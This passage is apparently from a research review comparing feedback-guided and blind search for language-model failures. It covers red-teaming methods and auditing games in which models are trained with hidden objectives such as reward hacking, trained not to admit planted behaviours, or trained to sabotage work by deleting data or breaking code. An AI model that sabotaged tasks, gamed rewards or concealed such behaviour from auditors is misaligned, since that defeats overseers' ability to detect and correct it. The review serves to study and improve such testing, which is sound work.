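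The paper's headline figure is much larger. Guided rewriting by a language model found 2.3 times as many verified failures as editing by fixed rules, such as deleting a word. That figure mostly measures the quality of the rewriting, since half of the results for the simpler edits also used guidance. Averaged across guided and random choices, rewriting a word produced failures 4.27% of the time, compared with 1.48% for deleting one. Better rewriting therefore almost tripled the failure rate, while using guidance to choose which word to change raised it by less than a fifth.

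Deletion finds verified failures faster than guided rewriting, about one every 15 seconds compared with one every 100, because each attempt is quicker. Making and checking a rewritten text took 4.71 seconds on average, while a rule-based edit took 0.22 seconds. But many of the failures that deletion finds are poor tests. In a sample that people reviewed, 74% of the rewritten texts kept their meaning and read naturally, compared with 19% of the texts with a deleted word.

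The guided choice also needs one extra run of the target for each word in the text, with that word hidden. The comparison gives both methods the same number of changed texts but doesn't count these extra runs. They should add little computation here, because the targets are much smaller than the model that rewrites the text. On a large, slow target, a gain of less than a fifth would not justify 50 extra runs for a 50-word text.

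### How well the baselines isolate feedback

The comparisons can be sorted by how much the two sides differ apart from feedback, starting with the closest match:

| Comparison | Other differences | Guided | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues: BasinLens and random search | Almost none | 54.7% of searches succeed | 10.9% |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury: highest failure rate and random choice | Almost none, but repeated failures count | 166.2 total harm weight | 59.9 |
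| Chen and Besenk: guided and random choice of word | Uncounted runs to rank the words | 4.63% of tests fail | 3.91% |
| BLOOM-WILT: revised questions and independent conversations | Planning of each conversation | 66.2% average rating | 51.0% |
| *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*: reinforcement learning and sampling | Half a million earlier runs, plus training | Over 40% of tests fail | 3.7% |
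| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury: full method and scenarios in turn | Harm weights and scenario features | 215.4 total harm weight | 62.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues: adaptive tests and stored prompts | A model that writes new tests | 8.1–77% of tests fail | 0–5.5% |

In the first four rows, the guided search still does better, so weak baselines don't fully explain the advantage of feedback. That advantage ranges from less than a fifth in the study of word choice to a factor of five in the search for rare forecast errors. The two largest of these gains came from ordinary statistical rules that used numerical scores or counts of failures.

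Evidence is more mixed when a language model reads the earlier results and decides what to try next. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-TTT* that, with 120 attempts per item, two procedures that fed earlier results back as text did worse than independent sampling, while a searcher retrained during the search did better.

When a language model writes the tests, none of the comparisons uses the stricter control that hides only the earlier results. A gain could therefore come from avoiding repeated tests, and a loss from a long history that distracts the model or narrows the range of tests it writes.

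## Experiments that search for categories of failing inputs

A single failing question reveals little about what else will fail, and few users will type exactly the same words. In some experiments, researchers therefore search for a description that covers many failing inputs, such as "casual requests for a recommendation". For a language model, such a description is the closest counterpart to the refined hypothesis in abstraction refinement, because researchers can use it to predict the results of tests that nobody has run.

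### Weak subgroups of existing data

Subgroup discovery, or slice discovery, starts from a labelled data set on which a model has already run. A program groups similar items that the model often gets wrong, and a person works out what the items in each group have in common.

The resulting description can fit the group and still be wrong about which inputs the model tends to fail on. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 photos of dogs on grass, and an image classifier gets 30 of them wrong. If the program puts 20 of those errors into one group, "dogs on grass" describes all 20, but the classifier is right about 97% of such photos.

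*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) observed this problem in a study with 15 participants. Even when a description matched most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fit the description. Participants also formed different hypotheses from the same group. The study found preliminary evidence that looking at these groups has some benefit over looking at a random sample of errors.

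In a study of 22 people, *VLSlice* (2023) found that participants who used its interactive tool collected more images, in more coherent groups, than those who didn't. Coherence measures whether the images in a group belong together, not whether the model fails on them.

To find out whether a description identifies a real weakness, a tester needs new items chosen only because they fit the description. A fixed data set may contain few such items, but a language model can write as many as the tester needs.

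### The parts of abstractive red-teaming

Rahn and colleagues built their method, abstractive red-teaming, around such new questions. It uses two models to write tests and two to score them.

The category generator writes descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The query generator then writes a question that fits the description. To train both, the researchers collected 1.4 million questions, mostly from public records of conversations with chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, listed ten attributes of each question, such as its topic, tone and format. The researchers combined these into categories of one to four attributes each. They trained the category generator to write categories in roughly the proportions found in this collection, and the query generator to turn a category back into a question.

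A third model produces the violation score, the learned rating described earlier. It has a separate version for each of the 12 principles. To create the training data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers of varying quality, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini chose the worse answer in each pair. A category's score is again the average over 16 questions.

The fourth model is a filter that rates how innocent a question is. If the rating falls below a chosen threshold, the question gets the lowest possible score, however bad the answer is. Without the filter, the search often finds questions that openly ask for bad behaviour. A high threshold restricts the search to questions that an ordinary user might ask.

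### Two search algorithms

The first algorithm trains the category generator by reinforcement learning:

1. The generator writes 16 categories, arranged in eight pairs.
2. The query generator writes 16 questions for each category, the target answers them, and the scoring model rates the answers.
3. Each category earns the highest of its 16 scores, and the algorithm subtracts the score of the other category in the pair. If the two earn 6 and 2, the results are +4 and −4.
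4. Training makes the generator more likely to write categories with positive results and less likely to write those with negative ones.

Each round takes 256 questions, so the budget of 102,400 allows 400 rounds. The final ranking uses average scores, but rewarding the highest score during training led to better averages. The query generator doesn't change, which keeps the questions close to what people really type.

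The second algorithm, the loop described earlier, involves no training. A language model builds each category from a pool of the five highest-scoring questions so far. New questions from that category, shortened versions of it and random categories then enter the pool if they score high enough.

An invented example shows one round on a smaller scale, with three questions in the pool and three attributes per category. The principle is that the assistant must not claim to have a life history. The pool contains casual requests for a pasta sauce, a curry and a steak recipe, with scores of 6, 5 and 4. Each time, the target recommended a dish and described eating it as a child. The language model therefore writes the category "The query asks about food. The query uses casual language. The query asks for a recommendation." The algorithm tests eight new questions:

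| Attributes kept | New question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Food, casual, recommendation | any nice soup for a cold day?? | 5 |
| Food, casual, recommendation | good snack for a party? | 3 |
| Casual, recommendation | fun film for tonight? | 8 |
| Food, casual | how long do u boil an egg | −3 |
| Casual | hey whats a good beach in spain | 7 |
| Recommendation | Please recommend an accounting textbook. | −2 |
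| None (random category) | Translate this letter into German. | −5 |
| None (random category) | What caused the First World War? | −4 |

The pool now contains the questions about the film, the beach and the pasta sauce, with scores of 8, 7 and 6. Only one concerns food, so the language model drops the food attribute and keeps the other two. Its instructions require a fixed number of attributes, so it adds a third, such as "The query is a single short sentence", which may be unrelated to the failures. The algorithm scores the new category on 16 more questions and begins the next round.

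In the real experiments, each category has five attributes and each round tests 240 questions. Of these, 40 come from random categories and 40 from each number of attributes from one to five.

### Results against random categories

Rahn and colleagues applied the method to seven models, but their scored comparison covers only four. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on all 12 principles, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 Mini on four principles each. The other three models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, appear only in examples.

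The baseline draws categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the one with the highest average score. The researchers compare this to simulating a deployment, because the generator imitates natural use. They ran each method three times. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the best categories had these average scores after 102,400 questions:

| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Loop with a pool |
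|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No abuse of the user | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Random sampling came last in all 24 combinations of model and principle. On Llama, reinforcement learning beat it by 3.4 to 10.2 points and the loop by 2.2 to 9.0. These gaps are large, since a 2-point difference corresponds to an 88% chance that a judge will pick the higher-scoring answer as the worse one.

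The loop improved much faster than reinforcement learning at small budgets, but usually levelled off at a lower score. By the end, reinforcement learning scored higher on 11 of Llama's 12 principles.

The baseline is close to an ideal no-feedback control for reinforcement learning, since it uses the same generators, scoring model and number of questions, but without the training. The loop also benefits from having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write its categories. The budget counts only questions to the target, not the compute used for training or for running Claude.

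The researchers did not re-score the winning categories on fresh questions, so luck in selecting them may have inflated all these scores. But random sampling had 6,400 categories to choose from, which also gave it many chances at a lucky high score, so luck is unlikely to explain why it did worse.

A bigger limitation is that Rahn and colleagues simplified the comparison by using the unfiltered score, which gives full credit for bad behaviour that the user requested. In one set of runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, reinforcement learning found a category of instructions to be aggressive, and the loop found a category of requests for harsh insults. The surprising failures on innocent questions come from separate searches with the filter on, and the paper reports no scores for random sampling with the filter. The comparison therefore shows that search with feedback finds categories with higher violation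 scores, but not how much feedback helps to find ordinary questions that lead to failures.

Feedback made less difference in a study of models that answer questions about images. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that a target model would get wrong. The trained model found 126 failures, 16% more than the 109 found by the best baseline. It also covered 11 skills that no baseline had explored, which may matter more than the higher count to a developer who wants a list of weaknesses.

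### From a category to failures in deployment

Rahn and colleagues argue that a failing category predicts failures in deployment, because some users will ask questions in that category. The number of failures to expect depends on how common those questions are and how often the system fails on them.

The researchers measured the second quantity for a few categories, using fresh questions and a judge that looked for one specific behaviour. In one category, Russian-speaking users ask for a certain number of disadvantages of Paris, based on the arguments of tourists who have suffered from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers presented migrants as a problem about 29% of the time. Suppose a service receives 10 million questions a day, and one in 100,000 belongs to this category. The expected number of failures per day is

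10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.29 = 29.

If the category were a thousand times rarer, the service would produce such an answer only about once a month.

The share of one in 100,000 is invented, because the paper doesn't measure how common its categories are. A developer could estimate the share by having a model check which questions in a sample of real traffic fit the description. At one in 100,000, a sample as large as the 1.4 million training questions would contain about 14 matches. Running the target on those matches would also test the description on real users' questions, which may differ from the query generator's because a category described in words has imprecise boundaries.

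The search itself does not account for how common a category is, so it can favour a narrow category over a more important one. Suppose 1,000 questions a day fit a broad category and 10% of them, or 100, get bad answers. A tenth of the 1,000 questions also ask for a numbered list, and 20% of those get bad answers. A search for the highest average failure rate would choose the narrower category because its rate is twice as high, even though it accounts for only 20 of the 100 failures.

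Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this, because it keeps adding attributes as the score rises and sometimes ends with more than ten. The loop is limited to five attributes, so its categories are usually broader. A developer who wants to prevent as many failures as possible should rank categories by frequency multiplied by failure rate, and also weight them by harm if some failures are worse than others.

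### Checking whether the attributes matter

The researchers also tested whether each attribute of the Paris category contributed to the failures by replacing one attribute at a time, for example changing Paris to Rome or Russian to Ukrainian. All 20 replacements lowered the failure rate. Like the guided tester's changes to the booking request, these tests show which details matter, but they were run after the search and did not guide it.

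In another category, users ask in Chinese for a short, casual essay about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often responded with memories of its own childhood in China. When the researchers removed attributes from the description one by one, the request to be concise mattered least, followed by the length limit. A developer could drop such details and get a broader category with nearly the same failure rate.

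Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, also looked for the causes of failures in the training data. Their search tool, SURF, looks for useful behaviours that appear in the wrong place, such as refusing a harmless request or writing code that nobody asked for. It adjusts how often it uses each question attribute from a fixed list. A judge rates every answer from 0 to 100, and an attribute's weight is the total score of the top-scoring questions that have it. If "formal vocabulary" appears in two of these questions, with scores of 80 and 60, and "mentions sport" appears in one with a score of 70, the next round draws the first attribute twice as often.

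The main results include no blind baseline, so they don't show how much this reweighting helps. The researchers did re-test the top 45 questions from each of nine searches, rewording each question 20 times and sampling 100 answers to each version. The failure rates were mostly in the tens of per cent, and rewording lowered them only slightly, so these failures didn't depend on a single chance answer or one exact wording.

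The researchers then studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. SURF had found that Tülu 3 writes unwanted code when a question uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single set of coding exercises. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the training data causes the unwanted code.

The researchers tested the suspected cause of a different failure by changing the training data. Tülu 3 sometimes rejects true claims in questions such as "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" About 250 of its training examples used the same form of question to teach it to reject false claims. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the mistake became less common. This is stronger evidence about the cause than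 more failing questions would be, because the researchers changed the training examples and saw the failure rate change.

### Testing explanations on new tasks

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions with known answers that a model gets wrong. It uses past failure rates to decide whether to try a new topic or vary an earlier question. A program then groups similar failures, and a language model describes each group. Passed tests can help set the limits of such a description.

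The language model receives a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. Suppose the target fails to add up a bill with a discount but succeeds without it. The pair suggests that the discount matters, which a list of failures alone would not show.

When the same model wrote the questions for each method, Llama 3.1 8B failed 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions across five benchmarks, compared with 35–67% for two earlier methods. Neither earlier method is a no-feedback control, so the difference could come from parts of ProbeLLM's design other than feedback. ProbeLLM also writes its descriptions only after the search has ended, so they can't guide further tests.

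A later tool, *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that carry out tasks such as editing code and analysing data. When an agent fails, a language model reads the record of the run and proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error. The tool then uses the explanation to build new tasks that keep this trigger but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving the required report, the new task might be to query a database and save the result in a different format. Another model judges whether the agent repeats the error.

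The researchers tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Error recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks, so no verdict | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with a verdict, about half failed to predict any further errors, and only about a fifth met the two-thirds standard. So even an explanation that fits one failed run well is weak evidence about what the agent will do elsewhere.

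Some of the 48 may still be correct. If an agent makes an error in 10% of runs, there is a 39% chance that the error won't appear in any of three runs on each of three tasks. The 20 successful explanations are also uncertain, because every new task contained the proposed trigger. An explanation would therefore succeed even if the agent made the same error without the trigger. The tool would also need to test tasks without the trigger, just as a player of Wason's number game needs to try triples that don't fit the current hypothesis.

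Two people also checked the tool's descriptions of groups of failures. They accepted 90% of the descriptions as fitting a given failure and rejected 83% of similar descriptions from other groups. This is evidence that the descriptions are specific, but they checked only failures the tool had already found. The 1,244 failures were also spread over 565 groups, so many descriptions cover only one or two cases.

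Of 1,451 attempts to build a valid task, automatic checks rejected 349 and a model acting as reviewer rejected another 638. The most common problem it found was that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. Under the break-even rule, rejected attempts add to the resources each guided test requires, so this kind of search makes most sense when a confirmed explanation is much more valuable than another failing run.

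## Studies of human testers

Human testers also use earlier results to choose their next test, and psychologists were studying how people do this before chatbots existed. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the 2, 4, 6 game described earlier and told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, after eight triples on average. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. The ratio of triples that contradicted a student's stated ideas to triples that fitted them averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the other 22. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

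### When to test expected failures

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that such behaviour is often a reasonable habit rather than a refusal to be proved wrong. They called it positive testing, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts the property of interest. For someone looking for failures, a positive test is an input that the hypothesis predicts will fail, and a negative test is one that it predicts will pass. Whether either kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how the predicted failures relate to the real ones:

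| The hypothesis covers | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the failures, and no passes | No | Yes |
| All the failures, and some passes | Yes | No |
| Some of the failures, and some passes | Yes | Yes |
| None of the failures | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes Wason's game. In that case, a tester with a hypothesis can miss failures that a blind tester would find. Suppose the booking assistant also fails on month-crossing requests in Spanish. A tester who suspects only French never tries these requests. If they make up 2% of all requests, a blind tester has an 87% chance of meeting at least one in 100 runs.

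Positive tests, which try inputs the hypothesis predicts will fail, are more useful when failures are rare and the hypothesis is only partly right. Suppose a hypothesis predicts failures on 1% of inputs, the target fails on 1%, and half of the predicted failures are real. A random positive test then has a 50% chance of refuting the hypothesis, while a random negative test, which tries an input predicted to pass, has only about a 0.5% chance. This supports Klayman and Ha's conclusion that positive testing can work very well under realistic conditions.

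Their basic analysis assumes that every answer is correct and treats all wrong rules as equally wrong. Neither assumption fits language model testing. A pass on one positive test proves little if the model fails only some of the time, and developers care how many failures a rule misses. Making some of the tests blind gives some protection, because blind tests don't depend on the hypothesis.

Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment from 1980 in which Tweney and colleagues changed only the labels in Wason's game. They called each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. Players used even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded much more often, because they treated the labels as two rules and ran positive tests of each. A tester could likewise keep one hypothesis about where the target fails and another about where it works. A similar instruction had mixed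 effects on the language models that played the game.

### Tests suggested by a language model

People can often tell quickly whether a test is valid, but they write new tests slowly. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, therefore built a tool called AdaTest, in which a language model writes the tests and a person selects them:

1. The person chooses a topic and supplies a few tests. Each test pairs a text with a statement of what the target should or should not output.
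2. AdaTest shows the language model about seven tests from the topic. It tends to put the tests with the highest failure scores last, where they influence the model most. The model then writes new tests, typically between 25 and 150.
3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the target and shows the person the few that failed or came closest to failing.
4. The person keeps the valid tests, sorts them into topics and named subtopics, and starts another round.

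One user looked for complaints that a sentiment classifier would mistake for praise. The classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. Over several rounds, the user kept suggestions about pizza and Thai escargot that scored 0.28 and 0.60, then reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which scored 0.94.

AdaTest is mainly a search steered by scores, with a person rejecting invalid tests. The named subtopics can serve as hypotheses, but AdaTest does little to help the user check their limits. It encourages positive testing because it lists likely failures first, so the user rarely sees similar texts that the target handled correctly.

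Ribeiro and Lundberg base their claim that AdaTest makes people five to ten times more effective on two user studies that counted failures found per minute. In one, ten people with machine learning experience tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They had eight minutes for each task and used either AdaTest or CheckList, a tool for writing tests by hand or from templates. The order of the tools was random, and both tools immediately showed the target model's scores. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

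The other study had 24 participants without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that a content filter would label toxic. For each of two topics, they spent five minutes writing tests in an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people try to fool a model, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

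Testers always used AdaTest second in this study, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage. They also asked six other people whether they could imagine posting the statements themselves. These reviewers accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared the political view being expressed, so a tester's knowledge of the people affected can matter as much as the tool.

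Neither study isolates the effect of feedback, because the comparison tools also lacked a language model to write the tests. A no-feedback control would give users the same language model and the same number of suggestions, but would not show the model earlier results or sort the suggestions by score. Much of the five- to tenfold gain could come from having many more tests to choose from.

One of the paper's case studies comes closer to such a control. A team building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes had already used CheckList and GPT-3, the language model behind AdaTest, to find and repair failures. Two members then searched with AdaTest for an hour, and one spent about three more hours on repairs. On two new data sets, the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed tasks and false alarms, was about 77 after the AdaTest repairs and 66 after the earlier ones.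 This suggests that the loop provides a benefit beyond the language model's ability to write tests, although the team used AdaTest last and already knew the classifier well.

The user studies also relied on old models, both as the systems being tested and as the helper that made suggestions. A current model would write better suggestions, but a current model being tested might also fail less often on short sentences like these, so the size of the gain could be quite different today.

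### Help with forming hypotheses

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, an extension of AdaTest that lets users direct the search themselves. They can ask for tests in plain language, see all topics and results in a tree, and mark an answer "not sure". The researchers also watched six experts at work and turned their strategies into templates for requests. One expert saw a classifier label a sentence as happy when its writer had not been invited to a friend's wedding. The expert suspected that the sentence's cheerful first half had misled the classifier, and a template let users request more sentences with that pattern.

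Six technology workers used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three to test a commercial sentiment classifier and three to test a question-answering system built on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures per minute, and 37% of these came directly from the new templates. Earlier studies reported 0.2 to 0.5 failures per minute for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest, but their participants had easier tasks because they were given a topic and some starting tests. The AdaTest++ study had no comparison group, so its results don't show whether help with hypotheses leads testers to find more failures.

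The recordings are better evidence of how people use such help. In them, two participants saw a pattern in a few cases and tried it on new ones. One noticed that the classifier labelled neutral explanations of stigmatised situations as negative. This participant then asked for sentences about people's criminal histories, which produced eight failures, and tried the same idea on religion. The other kept adding numbers to a sum until the question-answering system got it wrong.

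Participants also made the mistake that Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts. One looked for bias against Mormons by requesting only sentences that expressed such bias. Rastogi and colleagues point out that unbiased sentences about Mormons would have shown whether mentioning the group alone caused the errors. Two others believed that the question-answering system couldn't do simple arithmetic, and didn't save the sums it got right. With only six participants, the study can't establish how common this mistake is, but it shows that people can still make it when using a tool for testing hypotheses, even though AdaTest++ could have generated the missing tests as easily as the ones they requested.

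### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while watching a model's answers and try to make it fail. Developers often train new models on these examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether the examples are useful beyond the model they were written to fool. They randomly assigned 741 online workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. BERT and ELECTRA are early language models, used here to pick out the answer to a question from a short passage.

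All three groups saw the same passages and wrote five questions about each for a base pay of 75 cents. Workers who were trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success. Writing questions without a model thus resembles undirected search, and writing them with one resembles guided search. However, the bonus also gave the guided workers a stronger reason to write hard questions.

The workers did respond to the feedback. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 written to fool BERT and 50 that succeeded in fooling it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to ask about other things because BERT was good at dates.

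However, the questions written with feedback were only slightly harder for BERT. It answered 29.6% of a random selection of them exactly right, compared with 32.5% of ordinary questions about the same passages. Its scores on a more lenient measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, were 45.2 and 49.1. The selection should exaggerate the difference, since it includes only questions about passages on which someone had fooled BERT at least once. The paper prints the same figures for ELECTRA, which may be a copying error, but a third model, RoBERTa, shows a similar gap. When failures are this common, feedback can help only a little, as the break-even rule predicts.

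To measure the value of the questions for training, the researchers built sets of equal size with the same number of questions per passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set:

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection of questions written to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
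| Questions others wrote to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on questions written to fool BERT helped RoBERTa answer questions written to fool RoBERTa, so the two models apparently shared some weaknesses. It also helped with DROP, whose makers had used a similar adversarial method. But on most ordinary test sets, training on ordinary questions worked better. For BERT, the advantage was significant on nine of 12 outside sets and exceeded ten percentage points on six of them.

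Training only on attempts that made the model fail usually gave worse results than training on a random selection of all attempts. A collection of failures over-represents the kinds of questions the searchers happened to pursue and leaves out the cases the model already handled well. Adding the original training data narrowed the gap but did not always close it.

Ribeiro and Lundberg got better results by mixing failures with an equal amount of original data and testing again after each repair. Retesting mattered because early repairs often went too far. For example, one classifier stopped labelling neutral statements about immigration negative, but then labelled strong opinions about it neutral. After several rounds, accuracy on an outside set of question pairs rose from 44.4% to 53.8%, while data from CheckList lowered it to 32.9%. The two papers used different tasks, so comparing them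 doesn't show which difference in method mattered most.

### The wording of instructions

Before testers have any results, their instructions influence where they look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some organisers asked for bad behaviour of any kind, while others named a single risk and listed its subtypes.

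The researchers then measured the effect of such differences in a simulation where a language model played the tester. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The tester, the guided search procedure and the judge, another language model, stayed the same. Across five targets, the 20,812 usable attempts had these success rates:

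| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad risk / narrower risk / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

The researchers deliberately varied only the property in the first row. The examples and definitions were already in the five original texts, so their apparent effects could come from other differences between those texts. The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. A precise idea of what to look for can therefore focus a search or confine it to an unproductive area.

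The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of target did (1.31). Finding few failures of one kind may reflect the instructions as well as the target, so two exercises with different instructions can't fairly rank two models. Nobody knows whether these figures hold for people, who may interpret the same wording more loosely or draw on experience that the simulated tester lacked. Feffer and colleagues intend their simulation to encourage studies with human testers, not to replace them.

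## Planted failures and deployed systems

Most experiments count the failures that a search found, but they can't show how many it missed, because nobody knows how many the target had. Researchers can get closer to an answer by planting a known flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it, or by comparing test results with what happens in use.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and a second team tries to identify the flaw without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) proposed such games as a way to check audits. The hidden objective of the model in that paper was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

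Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team can't replay the game once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the teams with language models. An investigator agent chatted with the target, searched its training data, examined its internals and tested hypotheses about what was wrong. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

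Extra attempts alone could explain this gain. If four independent investigators each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43% of the time, and the pooled result will match that rate if whoever pools the findings can recognise the right answer. The result is a good reason to run an investigation from scratch several times, but it doesn't show that pooling adds anything more. Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on other targets.

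A different agent searched broadly, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. People had to review many transcripts to get this result. The two agents' success rates can't be compared because the agents had different targets. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval around the 70% success rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

### Adding breadth to an investigation

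AuditBench is a larger set of targets, with 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours such as flattering the user or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in each model through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per target with each set of tools:

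| Tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from a fixed set of scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three other ways of sampling from the target | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The last two rows use the same three ways of sampling, so the gain of about 20 percentage points comes from the batches of varied prompts. The investigator could give the second model a hint, so earlier results could still guide the search. But the 25,000-token limit applied only to the investigator's own writing, so the batches also allowed many more runs of the target. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from varying the prompts and how much came from the extra runs.

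The fixed scenarios come from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a model turns a short instruction into a long conversation with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 instructions and gave the investigator the 50 most suspicious transcripts. With the transcripts, the investigator was more successful than with chat alone at identifying targets that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less successful at identifying targets that withhold information to protect animals (37, down from 60).

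One reason is that investigators with access to Petri's summaries often stopped exploring. Those that read them questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only investigators, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself. A broad search can give the guided search a wrong hypothesis to pursue, much as a lucky reading trapped the local search in the magnet experiment. Investigators also misinterpreted accurate evidence. The summaries for one behaviour described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery.

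Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the 16 runs instead of pooling them, so AuditBench doesn't directly measure the value of repeated attempts, but one case gives an idea of it. The chat-only investigator identified a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, 16 new attempts would have a 64% chance of including a success, and somebody would have to pick the right answer out of 160 guesses. With varied prompts from a second model, two of the three sampling methods succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so a single run of either was more likely to succeed than 16 runs of the chat-only investigator.

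### False alarms in audits

Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, and the scoring does not penalise the investigator's nine other guesses. An auditor of a real model may have nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) therefore included innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

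The researcher classified all five correctly, which random guessing would do once in 32 attempts. Without the researcher, Petri's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts showed clear sabotage by the other two and scored high, but averaging hid this evidence. For example, if 20 of a model's 2,000 transcripts score 10 and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, barely above 3. The innocent models also misbehaved in minor ways, so a small rise didn't stand out.

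The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This approach combines a broad search with a closer look at its worst results, and the reading also guards against mistakes by the judge. Treutlein and colleagues did not compare it with a hypothesis-driven investigator on the same budget. They trained the saboteurs to do harm but not to hide it, so the audit tested whether their methods catch an easy case.

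Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured false alarms more exactly. They trained eight models on records of stroke patients to predict death or disability, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query them for predictions, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws.

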